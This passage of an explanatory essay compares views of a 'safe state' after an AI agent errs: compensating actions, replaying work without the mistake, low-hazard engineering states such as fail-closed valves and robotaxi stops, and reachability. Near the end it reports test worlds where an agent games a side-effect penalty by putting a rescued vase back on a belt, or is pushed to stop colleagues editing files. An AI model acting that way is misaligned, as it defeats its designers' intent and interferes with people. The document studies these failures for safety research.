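RAC also makes the risky assumption that a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. The wholesaler's email tool has no "unsend" counterpart, so RAC could report a complete rollback while the wrong price list was still in the customer's mailbox. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may need more work.

### When the compensation fails

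Garcia-Molina and Salem recognize that a compensation may contain a bug, leaving the system unable to finish the saga or cancel it. They suggest providing a second program that does the same job in another way, or asking a programmer to fix the first one. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, because a waiting saga holds no locks and other users can carry on. But those users may be working with data that the system has only partly compensated.

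A crash can also prevent the compensation from running. An ordinary undo needs only the log, but a saga needs the programs that carry out its compensations. Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicFaaS*, tested a trip-booking program that contained its own compensations. When a simulated service rejected a call, the program canceled its earlier bookings but could not take back a confirmation email. When the researchers shut the program down partway through, it canceled nothing. Their alternative, which logs outgoing calls and runs the compensations from outside the program, left no effects behind in any of the failures they tested.

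In other cases the agent cannot tell whether there is anything to compensate for. Suppose it sends a payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If it requests a refund without checking, it may get back money it never paid, and if it repeats the payment, it may pay twice.

The usual answer is to make operations idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. The agent attaches a unique key to each request, and the service ignores a second request with the same key. The agent can then repeat a payment or refund request until it receives a clear reply. But this works only if the service supports these keys. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on twelve workflows that break off after a change has taken place but before the confirmation arrives. One allocates bank dividends in a ledger that does not detect repeated entries, so an agent that tried again could credit the same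 dividend twice.

Retries also don't fix an action that was wrong from the start. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that repeated execution can reliably reach the wrong result, and recommends checking the outcome itself. If the wholesaler's agent put another wrong price in its correction email, a unique key would only ensure the customer received that email once.

### Permission to compensate

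A compensation is a new action, and the agent may lack permission to take it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents under controlled permissions, requires separate authorization for any compensation. A company may have good reason to want this, because an agent that can issue refunds whenever it believes it has made a mistake could do more damage than the original mistake.

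Permissions can also expire. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes limiting an agent to unexpired permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds. Under such a policy, an agent that was allowed to place an order in the morning might be unable to cancel it in the afternoon. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any rollback mechanism, and that none tested rolling back a tool's side effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

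Defenders of the view can reply that people should declare compensations before the agent starts, when there is still time to test them and grant the permissions they need. Heisterberg and colleagues propose a shared catalog, maintained by the platform or the service providers, that lists the reverse of each call. RAC can read the same information from tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. MCP has no field for this information, so Perera and colleagues added one. The standard does have four labels for a tool's behavior, but none specifies how to compensate for the tool's effects. Trofimov and Novikov found that 26 percent of the 98,291 tools they examined, all listed through the official MCP registry, carried none of these labels.

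### Consistent by which rules?

A compensation can work as designed and still leave a bad state that satisfies all the written rules. In the airline example, the rule is that reservations must not exceed seats. A program that responded to the group's cancellation by canceling everyone else's reservations too would satisfy this rule, because zero reservations do not exceed 100 seats.

Korth and colleagues rule out such a program with two further requirements. A compensation that directly follows its transaction must cancel it exactly. A compensation must also preserve what the dependents have achieved, unless undoing the transaction would itself destroy those results. The family in the second row of the table therefore keeps its seats. But the programmer who writes the compensation has to know what the dependents were trying to achieve, and may not know who they are.

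The people affected may also be outside the system. Trofimov and Novikov call it phantom compensation when an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it and the supplier's action remains. Suppose the wholesaler corrects the price list, apologizes by email and cancels the order for two hundred pumps. Every rule in the wholesaler's database now holds, but the customer may already have promised the pumps to a builder at a price based on 49.44 euros each.

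The wholesaler could add a rule that it will honor any price a customer has relied on, or pay for the loss, but that would protect this customer only because someone has now thought of the case. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, therefore lets software compensate on its own only if it can satisfy the stated rules again within a set period. Otherwise the system blocks the change or passes the case to a person. The order stands at 49.44 euros until someone at the wholesaler calls the customer, and that person could then learn about the builder and agree on a price that no rule would have produced.

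## The view that a safe state is the one that would exist without the agent's action

Restoring last night's copy of the price list would remove the agent's mistake, but also the product a colleague added at ten o'clock. Under the no-action view, the safe state is today's list without the wrong price of 49.44 euros or anything that followed from it, such as a quote a program calculated using that price.

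This view is stricter than the compensation view because it requires the system to reach the state that would have existed without the agent's action, a hypothetical that Korth and colleagues used for comparison. To find that state, software returns to an earlier one and reruns the later work.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter, and the server discards legitimate mail for a day. With the email tool that Brown and Patterson built, the operator first rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a point before the change, because nobody may know exactly what the fault has corrupted. The operator then repairs the filter, and the tool replays the day by delivering the incoming mail again and repeating what users did in their mailboxes.

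Replay works because the tool logs what users asked for, not what the server did. A program between the users and the server records each request, such as "delete this message", before the server processes it. If the log held the server's results instead, replaying it would discard the legitimate mail again.

Users may notice the repair, for example when a message they read yesterday is missing because the corrected filter blocks it. The tool compares what each user saw the first time with what the replay produces, and if something has changed or disappeared, it puts a message in the user's mailbox to apologize and explain. If a user deleted an email after reading it and the replay changes its text, the reason for deleting it may no longer hold. The tool can then cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

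The tool also deliberately leaves some requests out of the replay. Suppose the server rejected a folder name and the user picked another. The tool does not create the first folder, even if the repaired server would accept its name, because the user has already reacted to the failure.

Brown and Patterson tested the tool on half an hour of peak traffic from 10,000 simulated users. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes, mostly because they had to work around a limit of their storage system, whose own restore function took eight seconds. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so it took about 23 minutes. In normal use, the tool added about half a second to the median mail-reading session, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of logs. These figures show that the method was practical in 2003, but Brown and Patterson left the question of how well it repairs real operators'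 mistakes to a later study.

### Re-executing only what the mistake touched

Replaying a whole day is wasteful if the mistake affected only a few things. Retro, a system from 2010, avoids this by recording what each action read and wrote. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, designed it to repair a computer after a break-in, but the method also suits the price list. Suppose the wholesaler keeps the list in a database with one row per product, and the log shows four actions:

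| Time | Action | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent enters the pump's price | – | Pump row: 49.44 |
| 10:00 | A colleague adds a valve | – | Valve row: 120.00 |
| 10:30 | A program prepares a quote for 200 pumps | Pump row | Quote: 9,888 |
| 11:00 | A colleague corrects a customer's address | Customer row | Customer row |

The repair goes through the actions in order:

1. It restores the pump row to 480 euros and replaces the agent's entry with the correct one, 494.40.
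2. The colleague who added the valve read nothing that has changed, so the valve stays.
3. The quote program read the pump row, which now holds a different value. The repair removes the old quote and runs the program again, which gives 98,880 euros.
4. The address correction does not depend on the pump or the quote, so it stays too.

If another program had used the quote, the repair would have to check that program next.

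The result depends on how detailed the log is. If it recorded only that people had opened "the price list", the colleague's valve entry would appear to depend on the wrong pump price, and someone might have to enter the valve again. But a program that counts the products would read the pump row and return the same number after the repair, so nothing that used its count would need to run again.

Retro uses both kinds of detail. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an attacker, Eve, adds an account to a computer's password file. The administrator then adds an account for Alice, who logs in. The login program reads the whole file, including Eve's entry. Retro re-runs only the function that looked up Alice's entry, gets the same answer and leaves her login alone. In one real attack, where an intruder had changed the administrator's password, checks of this kind reduced the number of processes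 Retro had to repair from 430 to 1, and the number of files from 274 to 4.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks and mistakes: two that they recorded on a decoy computer, two that they designed to be difficult, and six from earlier research. Retro repaired all ten and kept the legitimate work. Six repairs needed no human help, and in two the administrator only had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker. In the other two, people had to redo affected work by hand. One of these involved a tampered login program, so every later login depended on the attack. On a single processor core, recording everything slowed a conference website by 35 percent and the heaviest workload by 127 percent, and it produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day.

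A year later, *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, by Chandra, Kim and colleagues, extended the method to websites with a system called Warp. Given a patch for a security flaw, Warp re-runs the past requests that used the faulty code as if the patch had already been in place, so the administrator does not have to find the attack. If a request gives the same result as before, Warp leaves it alone. A browser extension records users' clicks and typing so Warp can repeat their edits on the repaired page.

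Chandra and colleagues staged five attacks and one administrator's mistake on a wiki with 100 users, and Warp repaired all six. Four repairs left no conflicts for users to resolve, one left conflicts for three users, and one left conflicts for a single user. After an attack that planted a malicious script in a page, Warp re-ran 14 of 1,007 page visits and finished in 17 seconds, compared with three minutes for the original work. But when an attack tricked people into editing under the attacker's account, Warp had to re-run all 1,005 visits, which took 27 minutes, about nine times as long as the original work. In normal use, Warp reduced the number of pages the site could serve by about a quarter.

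Selective re-execution therefore takes more computation the further a mistake has spread, and can take more than the original work did. It also requires software to trace each change to its cause, which is still difficult on sites that handle many requests at once. *Ancora* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by isolating the operating-system calls that a malicious request triggers.

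### More than one world without the mistake

The first step of the worked example replaced the agent's wrong entry with the right one, but it could have removed the entry instead. The pump would then cost 480 euros and the quote would come to 96,000. Both results are free of the agent's mistake, so someone has to decide which one the wholesaler wants.

People's reactions cause a deeper problem, because no program can replay the customer's decision to find out how many pumps they would have ordered at the right price. The wholesaler can ask, but the customer has already seen the lower price, which may influence the answer.

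In software, too, more than one state could have existed without the agent's action. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that if an application does not always behave the same way, many repaired states may be possible. Warp guarantees only that it will produce one of them, which may not be the closest to the present state.

Kim and colleagues ran into a small case of this with Alice's account. The computer assigns a number to each new account, and Alice's number depended on whether Eve's account existed. Without Eve, Alice would have had a different number, and Retro would have had to re-run her entire session. They changed Retro so that it first tries to keep the number she already has. This is not strictly the state that would exist without Eve, but it seems better, since nobody cares about the number and Alice's session stays as it was.

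### Replaying a language model

Replay is less dependable with agents because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues point out in *Tracking State Footprints* (2027) that an agent's context, the text its model works from, cannot be reproduced after a failure because it contains the model's own earlier output. If the wholesaler re-runs an agent's afternoon of work to remove one wrong price, the second run may contain a new mistake.

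One remedy is to reuse recorded results. Warp does this for functions that return the time or a random number. *AgentRewind* (2026), a recovery layer for agents, returns to a checkpoint by restoring the model's earlier outputs and tool results from a log. This works for steps before the mistake, and it could work for later steps whose inputs have not changed. But a step that used the wrong price needs a new result, which is not in the log.

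There may be many such steps, since an agent that works in one long conversation can draw on anything earlier in it. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, treats every step as dependent on all the steps before it, so changing one step means re-running every step after it. Under that assumption, selective undo cannot save any of the work done after the mistake. To save some of it, a system has to record which facts each step relied on.

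*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents with long-term memory. Suppose a travel agent's memory contains another customer's preferences. The method traces the claims, plans, tool calls and newer memories that relied on the faulty record, and keeps those also supported by a source the fault did not affect. It then deletes the record and re-runs only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

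The method produced a correct answer in 85.3 percent of 150 constructed cases. The strongest alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, did so in 77.3 percent and needed more model calls. But the method's repairs were less durable. When Wang and colleagues asked the last question again using the repaired memory, 26.6 percent of the recovered cases failed, compared with 12.1 percent for the alternative. Re-running every step that could be re-run lowered the method's failure rate to 7.1 percent but took about 24 model calls per case instead of 6. For an agent that will keep using its memory for months, the extra calls may well be worth the money. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the method was told which memories were faulty.

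Other tools apply the idea elsewhere, with less evidence so far. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes how to remove one item of information from a running agent by returning to the last checkpoint before the item arrived, deleting it from the recorded inputs and replaying the rest. *DeepRewind* (2026) tracks which of a research agent's claims and plans depend on an early assumption, so it can withdraw them if the assumption proves wrong.

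EvoUndo, a software package, offers selective undo for the files and databases that agents change. It reverts one change and keeps later independent work, but blocks the reversal if later changes conflict with it. Its documentation gives no test results for this feature. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the package, studied changes that agents made to their own tools and settings. Of 197 changes that improved an agent but failed a reversibility test, a purpose-built solver could reverse 48 using a basic set of operations for saving and restoring state, and 191 using a larger set that also covered files and network connections. Selective undo may therefore depend as much on what a system can save before a change as on how well it reasons afterward.

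### What other people have already seen

None of these methods can make people forget what they have seen. Warp cannot take back private data that an attacker has read, and Wang and colleagues exclude irreversible external effects from what their method can undo. If a repair changes what a user's screen would have shown, Retro emails the user a comparison of the two versions. The email is honest and useful, but it would not exist without the attack. The wholesaler still has to send the customer a correction too, but it can use the no-action view to work out what the customer should have received.

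When replay cannot determine the result, these systems leave the decision to a person. If Warp cannot repeat a user's edit, perhaps because the attacker created the page, it continues with the rest of the repair. When the user next logs in, Warp shows them the original page, the repaired page and the edit, and prompts them to choose what to do.

The person may reasonably choose a state other than the one that would exist without the agent's action. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5*, a post by a company that sells backup software, describes an agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. Another system then lowers the forecast, and a third reassigns the staff who would have done the work. A salesperson also adds notes from a customer meeting. To establish "what should be true now", HYCU recommends keeping the notes, correcting the forecast and deciding separately whether to change the staffing.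 Without the agent's mistake, the staff would still be on their old project. But if they have already started work for another customer, their manager might prefer to leave them there.

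## The view that a safe state is a condition of low hazard

When the flame in a gas boiler goes out, a safety device closes the gas valve. The boiler is then safe in the low-hazard sense because no gas is flowing into it, and it would be equally safe if nobody had ever used it. Nobody has to find the boiler's last good state or work out how warm the building would be if the flame had stayed lit.

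Restoring, compensating and replaying all depend on a record of the past. A safety engineer doesn't need one, but does need to know what could cause harm from now on.

### Definitions that leave out the past

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic safety systems. A draft of its definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), describes a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC means "equipment under control", such as a machine, a vehicle or a chemical plant. Schneider Electric's glossary gives almost the same wording for motor drives as for process plants. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, is a little more specific. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives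 ISO 26262's definition as an item's "operating mode, in case of a failure," that is "without an unreasonable level of risk".

None of these definitions requires the equipment to have been in the safe state before. ISO 26262 mentions a failure only as the reason for entering the mode. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, leave out failure and propose the definition "State in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". By this definition, a car should also be in a safe state when nothing has gone wrong.

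The definitions therefore depend on what counts as safety. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A tolerable risk is one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". An unchanged machine can therefore become unsafe if people stop accepting injuries they once tolerated.

The standards also differ on what counts as harm. Stolte and colleagues point out that harm in ISO 26262 means only injury or damage to people's health. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, quotes a broader definition from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which adds damage to property or the environment. Under the narrower definition, a price list that offers a 494.40-euro pump for 49.44 euros is not a hazard. Anyone applying the low-hazard view to an office agent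 must first decide which losses count as harm.

The 1997 draft adds a note with two qualifications. First, the equipment under control (EUC) may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on the way from a hazardous condition to the final one. An overheating chemical reactor, for example, may need to cool before anyone can drain it. Second, sometimes "a safe state exists only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled", and that control may be needed for a short time or indefinitely. For an aircraft with an engine fire, any safe state in the air lasts only while someone or something is flying it.

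### Choosing a position for each valve

Engineers usually choose a safe state one output at a time. They list the hazards, ask which position of each valve, motor or switch would do less harm, and build the equipment so that it moves to that position when the power fails.

Suppose a plant heats a liquid with a gas burner and pumps it into a vessel, where it reacts and gives off more heat. Cooling water flows around the vessel. The main hazards are a gas explosion at the burner and a burst vessel.

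The gas valve should fail closed. If it stays open after the flame has gone out, unburned gas collects and may explode. If it closes unnecessarily, the liquid goes cold and the plant loses some production. The cooling valve should fail open. If it closes while the reaction is running, the vessel heats up and may burst. If it opens too far, the batch may be too cold to sell.

A spring in each valve pushes it toward the chosen position. Compressed air holds the valve in the other position, but only while the control system keeps sending an electrical signal. If the signal, the power or the air supply fails, the spring moves the valve to the chosen position without a computer having to diagnose the fault or an operator having to act.

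"Off" would poorly describe this plant's safe state, since one valve closes and the other opens. Opening the cooling valve helps only if there is water to flow through it. The same power cut would stop an electric pump, so the engineers might use gravity instead, by putting a water tank above the vessel.

Protective equipment can also cause accidents. Fowler distinguishes a safety function that fails to operate from one that operates at the wrong time or in the wrong way, which creates a risk that was not there before. In his notation, the actual reduction in risk is

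```
δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)
```

where δR(max) is the reduction that a faultless safety function would achieve, δR(c) is the risk from wrong operation and δR(l) is the risk from failing to operate. If a faultless shutdown system would prevent nine accidents in a thousand years, but the real one misses one of them and causes two of its own, it prevents a net six.

Designers call equipment "fail-safe" if a fault puts it in a safe condition, as happens here with the springs. IEC 61508 deliberately avoids the term. The draft explains that the concept may be useful for fairly simple systems that fail in well-defined ways, but that the standard also covers much more complex systems. An agent that can choose among hundreds of tools is not a simple system, although the program that cuts off its access can be.

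### Stopping a machine, a spacecraft and a car

Even for ordinary machines, there is more than one way to stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once. A conveyor belt coasts to a halt.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it. This suits a heavy spinning drum that would take minutes to slow down by itself.
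- Category 2 also makes a controlled stop but leaves the power on afterward. A robot arm can use it to hold a part in the air between two steps of its work.

An emergency stop has to be either category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which keeps power on until the machine has stopped. The choice depends on the machine's hazards. For example, a category 0 stop on a drum with an electric brake would disable the brake and leave the drum spinning for longer.

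Spacecraft have a safe state called safe mode. If the onboard computer meets a fault it cannot resolve, it suspends scientific work, switches off nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels toward the sun and waits for instructions from Earth. The spacecraft keeps moving and must keep controlling its orientation and temperature to survive, so this safe state requires continuous control.

Safe mode protects a spacecraft but can interrupt its task. NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before its only pass by Pluto, and controllers had it working again within days. For the pass itself, they had programmed it to recover from faults and continue observing, because it would have missed its chance to observe Pluto if it had waited in safe mode for instructions.

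A safe state for an automated vehicle is called a "minimal risk condition". When the driving system can no longer do its job, for instance because a sensor has failed or it has started to snow, the vehicle performs a maneuver to reduce the risk of a crash and normally comes to a stop. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists almost thirty possible reasons for such a maneuver.

The condition can be less safe than its name suggests. Kröger and Brettin stress that it is only the least risky state available, and that it may still be unacceptably risky. For example, a car with failing steering may have no better option than to stop in a highway lane, even if the risk of stopping there is unacceptable. Having a remote operator try to move it to the shoulder may be unacceptable too, because the connection might drop halfway or the car might swerve into a faster lane.

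Kröger and Brettin sensibly conclude from this that a vehicle's permitted operating area could exclude places where it cannot make an acceptable stop, even if it drives there perfectly well when nothing is wrong.

They also find that regulation covers little of what happens after the car stops. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle resume driving once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. If the cause remains, the rules don't cover how to remove the vehicle. A stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes, so someone eventually has to move the vehicle.

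### When stopping is not safe

A nuclear reactor is a clear example of a machine that may still be dangerous after it has stopped. Control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material it has produced continues to decay and give off heat. This decay heat is between 6 and 7 percent of the reactor's full thermal power immediately after shutdown, and still about half a percent a day later.

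For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than twenty metric tons of water an hour. Operators therefore have to keep cooling a reactor after it shuts down. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. The tsunami then disabled most of the backup power for cooling, and three cores melted.

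On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, left a safer state for a more dangerous one as a safety measure. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

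The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so the car set off toward the curb to reach a minimal risk condition. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it detected that its wheels were slipping and stopped. If it hadn't detected the slipping, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

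In Fowler's terms, this was a safety function that operated in the wrong way. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. After the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

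Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after any collision, and should not move until it knows where every pedestrian is, including anyone who may be under it. He suspects that Cruise chose to move its cars out of the way quickly because its robotaxis had drawn so much criticism for blocking traffic.

Waymo, another robotaxi company, had the opposite problem on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog developed, and some waited in streets that were already congested. Axios' *Power outage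 shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the remote workers advise the cars but do not drive them.

The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, based on data that Waymo gave the state regulator. The count covers stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

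A single car waiting at a dark intersection for advice is probably doing the right thing, but hundreds doing so during the same blackout block fire engines and each other. A risk assessment for one vehicle would miss this, because the hazard comes from many vehicles responding to the same event in the same way. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park so that it could bring them back in groups. It also promised to give the cars more information about power cuts. That information would not necessarily help in other emergencies, and in November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

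In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith blames part of the trouble on the definition of a minimal risk condition in SAE J3016, the document that classifies driving automation. The document sets no minimum standard for that condition, and Smith has been trying for four years to have one added. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably put it in a lower class of automation that relies on a person to take over.

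### Systems that have to keep working

These cases count against the habit of treating "stopped" as "safe". They count less against the low-hazard view itself, since its definitions never mention stopping. The view can accommodate a system that stays safe by continuing to work, and Stolte and colleagues offer terms for this:

| Behavior after a fault | Is the system safe? | Does it still do its job? |
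|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, at full performance |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, at reduced performance |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Either |

The terms apply to a particular fault or combination of faults, so a system may be fail-operational if one part breaks and fail-unsafe if two do.

Labels such as fail-safe also depend on which part of the system one looks at. Stolte and colleagues describe electronic steering with two motors, A and B. When motor A develops a fault, it switches itself off and stops turning the wheels, so motor A is fail-safe. Suppose the car needs up to 10 units of steering force. If motor B can supply all 10, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply 7 and the car can still drive safely, perhaps at a lower speed, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can supply only 2 and the car cannot hold a curve, the steering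 is fail-unsafe, even though motor A switched itself off as designed.

Whether a state is safe can also depend on the situation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not accept a car's maneuver as "minimal risk" if the car performs it without analyzing its surroundings.

This reply is convincing, but it gives up much of what made the valves attractive, because their springs work without any information. The Cruise car had different responses for different situations, but it misidentified its situation. A designer therefore has to weigh a fixed response that will sometimes be wrong against a flexible one that relies on a correct diagnosis when sensors and software are least reliable. Koopman's advice to wait for help after a collision is a compromise, but help may be slow to arrive, as it was in the blackout.

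### A low-hazard state for software agents

An operator can choose a safe state for a software agent in the same way as for a valve, by asking of each kind of action whether it is worse for it to continue or to stop. For the wholesaler's agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | If it continues wrongly | If it stops | After losing contact with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing price lists | More customers receive wrong prices | Customers wait | Hold the emails |
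| Ordering stock | Unwanted goods arrive | Shelves run low within days | Hold the orders and alert a buyer |
| Controlling the warehouse heating in winter | The building is too warm or too cold | Pipes may freeze overnight | Hand over to a thermostat |

Permissions can serve the same function as the compressed air. Suppose the agent's credentials expire after five minutes unless a separate monitoring program renews them. If the monitor crashes or someone withdraws approval, the credentials expire and the agent loses access without anyone having to find and stop it. The agent can still do damage before then, and at one email every ten seconds, it could send thirty more.

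Revoking an agent's credentials resembles a category 0 stop. It prevents new actions as long as services check the credentials each time, but a mail provider will still deliver messages it has already accepted. Revocation also prevents the agent from canceling an order it has just placed, so someone else needs permission to cancel it.

In read-only mode, the agent can still look things up, which helps if the operator wants it to investigate its own mistake. But the operator has to define "read" carefully, because even opening a web page can send confidential data to whoever runs the site, in the address that the agent requests.

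Freezing a queue holds back emails, orders or payments that the agent has prepared but not sent. The wholesaler can then inspect them, but a payment can become overdue while the queue is frozen, and a price list that was correct on Monday may be wrong when someone reopens the queue on Thursday.

All three measures leave the wrong price in the customer's mailbox, so they limit further harm only if the wholesaler also deals with how others may respond. If its shop accepts orders automatically, the customer can still buy two hundred pumps at 49.44 euros while the agent is in read-only mode. The wholesaler would also have to suspend automatic acceptance, which it may not think to do if it regards the agent as the only source of danger.

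### Halting halfway through a migration

Some software tasks pass through a dangerous state before they finish. Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies each record and deletes the original before moving to the next. It will switch the order program to the new database when it has moved them all. After 6,000 records, someone notices something odd and presses the stop button.

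The order program still reads the old database, so it can't find the 6,000 customers whose records have moved. If one of them places an order, the program opens a new account without the customer's discount or delivery address. Duplicate accounts accumulate all afternoon, even though the agent has stopped. The system would have worked normally if the agent had stopped before moving the first record or after the switch, but it stopped between the two. As with a saga stopped midway, the system may be unusable even if each completed step was correct.

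Stopping the agent more abruptly would not help. Something like a category 1 stop would be better, where the agent finishes the current record and a separate program suspends new orders before the agent loses access. The wholesaler would still be closed for business until someone completed or reversed the move.

The wholesaler can avoid most of the problem by having the agent copy all 10,000 records without deleting any, then compare the copies with the originals. The order program then switches to the new database in a single step, and the old one is deleted only later. If changes made during the copying also reach the new database, the order program has a complete set of records wherever the agent stops. Like the spring in the valve, this works because someone chose the safe position before the failure.

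### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that a "stop" button can halt them in a safe state. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it until December 2, 2027, for systems with listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

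Article 14(2) offers some guidance on what such a state might be, since it defines the purpose of human oversight as preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers more than ISO 26262 does, so a provider cannot call a halt safe merely because nobody gets hurt.

Suppose an AI system ranks 400 job applicants and passes the best to a recruiter as it goes along. If the recruiter stops it after 250, no machine is moving and no data is lost, but 150 people were never considered for the shortlist because of their place in the queue. To halt safely, the system might have to withhold the shortlist until it has assessed everyone, or mark it as incomplete so that a person reads the remaining applications.

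## The view that a safe state is one from which other states stay reachable

Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to tidy up its archive of old price lists. The agent could move the files to another folder or delete them. Neither would cause immediate harm, so both results may well be acceptable on the low-hazard view. On the reachability view, moving the files is better because the wholesaler can still bring them back, leave them where they are or delete them later, whereas deleting them now would remove that choice.

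On this view, a state's safety depends on what people can still do from it. As with the low-hazard view, how the system got there doesn't matter.

### Safe states in an operating system

The word "safe" has had a similar meaning in operating systems since the 1960s, when Edsger Dijkstra devised the banker's algorithm. It is named after a banker who has promised loans to several customers and must not run out of cash before any of them can repay. In a computer, the customers are programs and the cash is a limited resource such as memory. Each program declares in advance the most it may need. A state is safe if there is at least one order in which every program can receive its maximum, finish and return what it holds.

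Suppose a computer has 10 units of memory, of which 3 are free:

| Program | Holds | May still request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

This state is safe. B can take 2 units and finish, which leaves 4 free. A can take those and finish, which leaves 8 free, more than C needs.

Now C requests one unit. The system could grant it, but that would leave only 2 free. B could still finish and bring the number free to 3, but A and C might then each request 4 more, and neither could continue. The system therefore makes C wait.

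Granting the request would not have caused a failure by itself, since A might have finished without requesting its maximum. The system would only have lost its guarantee that everyone could finish.

The algorithm can guarantee this because it only has to ensure that every program finishes, and it is given each program's maximum needs. But people who give an agent a task rarely list everything they may want afterward.

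### Penalizing side effects

An agent trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase on the way, and will knock it over if that saves a step. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would have to think of every other object in the room as well.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty for disrupting the world:

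```
reward received = r − β · d(x; b)
```

Here r is the reward for the task, x is the state that the agent's action leads to, and b is the baseline, the state x is compared with. The deviation d measures how much worse x is than b, and β sets how heavily a deviation is penalized.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent banned from all irreversible actions cannot make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable penalty, the agent breaks the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but walks around the vase because the detour barely reduces its reward.

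### Choosing the baseline

An obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. This resembles the recorded-state view and has a similar weakness, because other people change things too. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent that is penalized for every departure from that state therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt. In an office, the same incentive could lead an agent to stop colleagues from editing files.

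The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, much like the target of the no-action view. It solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the dish anyway. But it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would now be broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can avoid this penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

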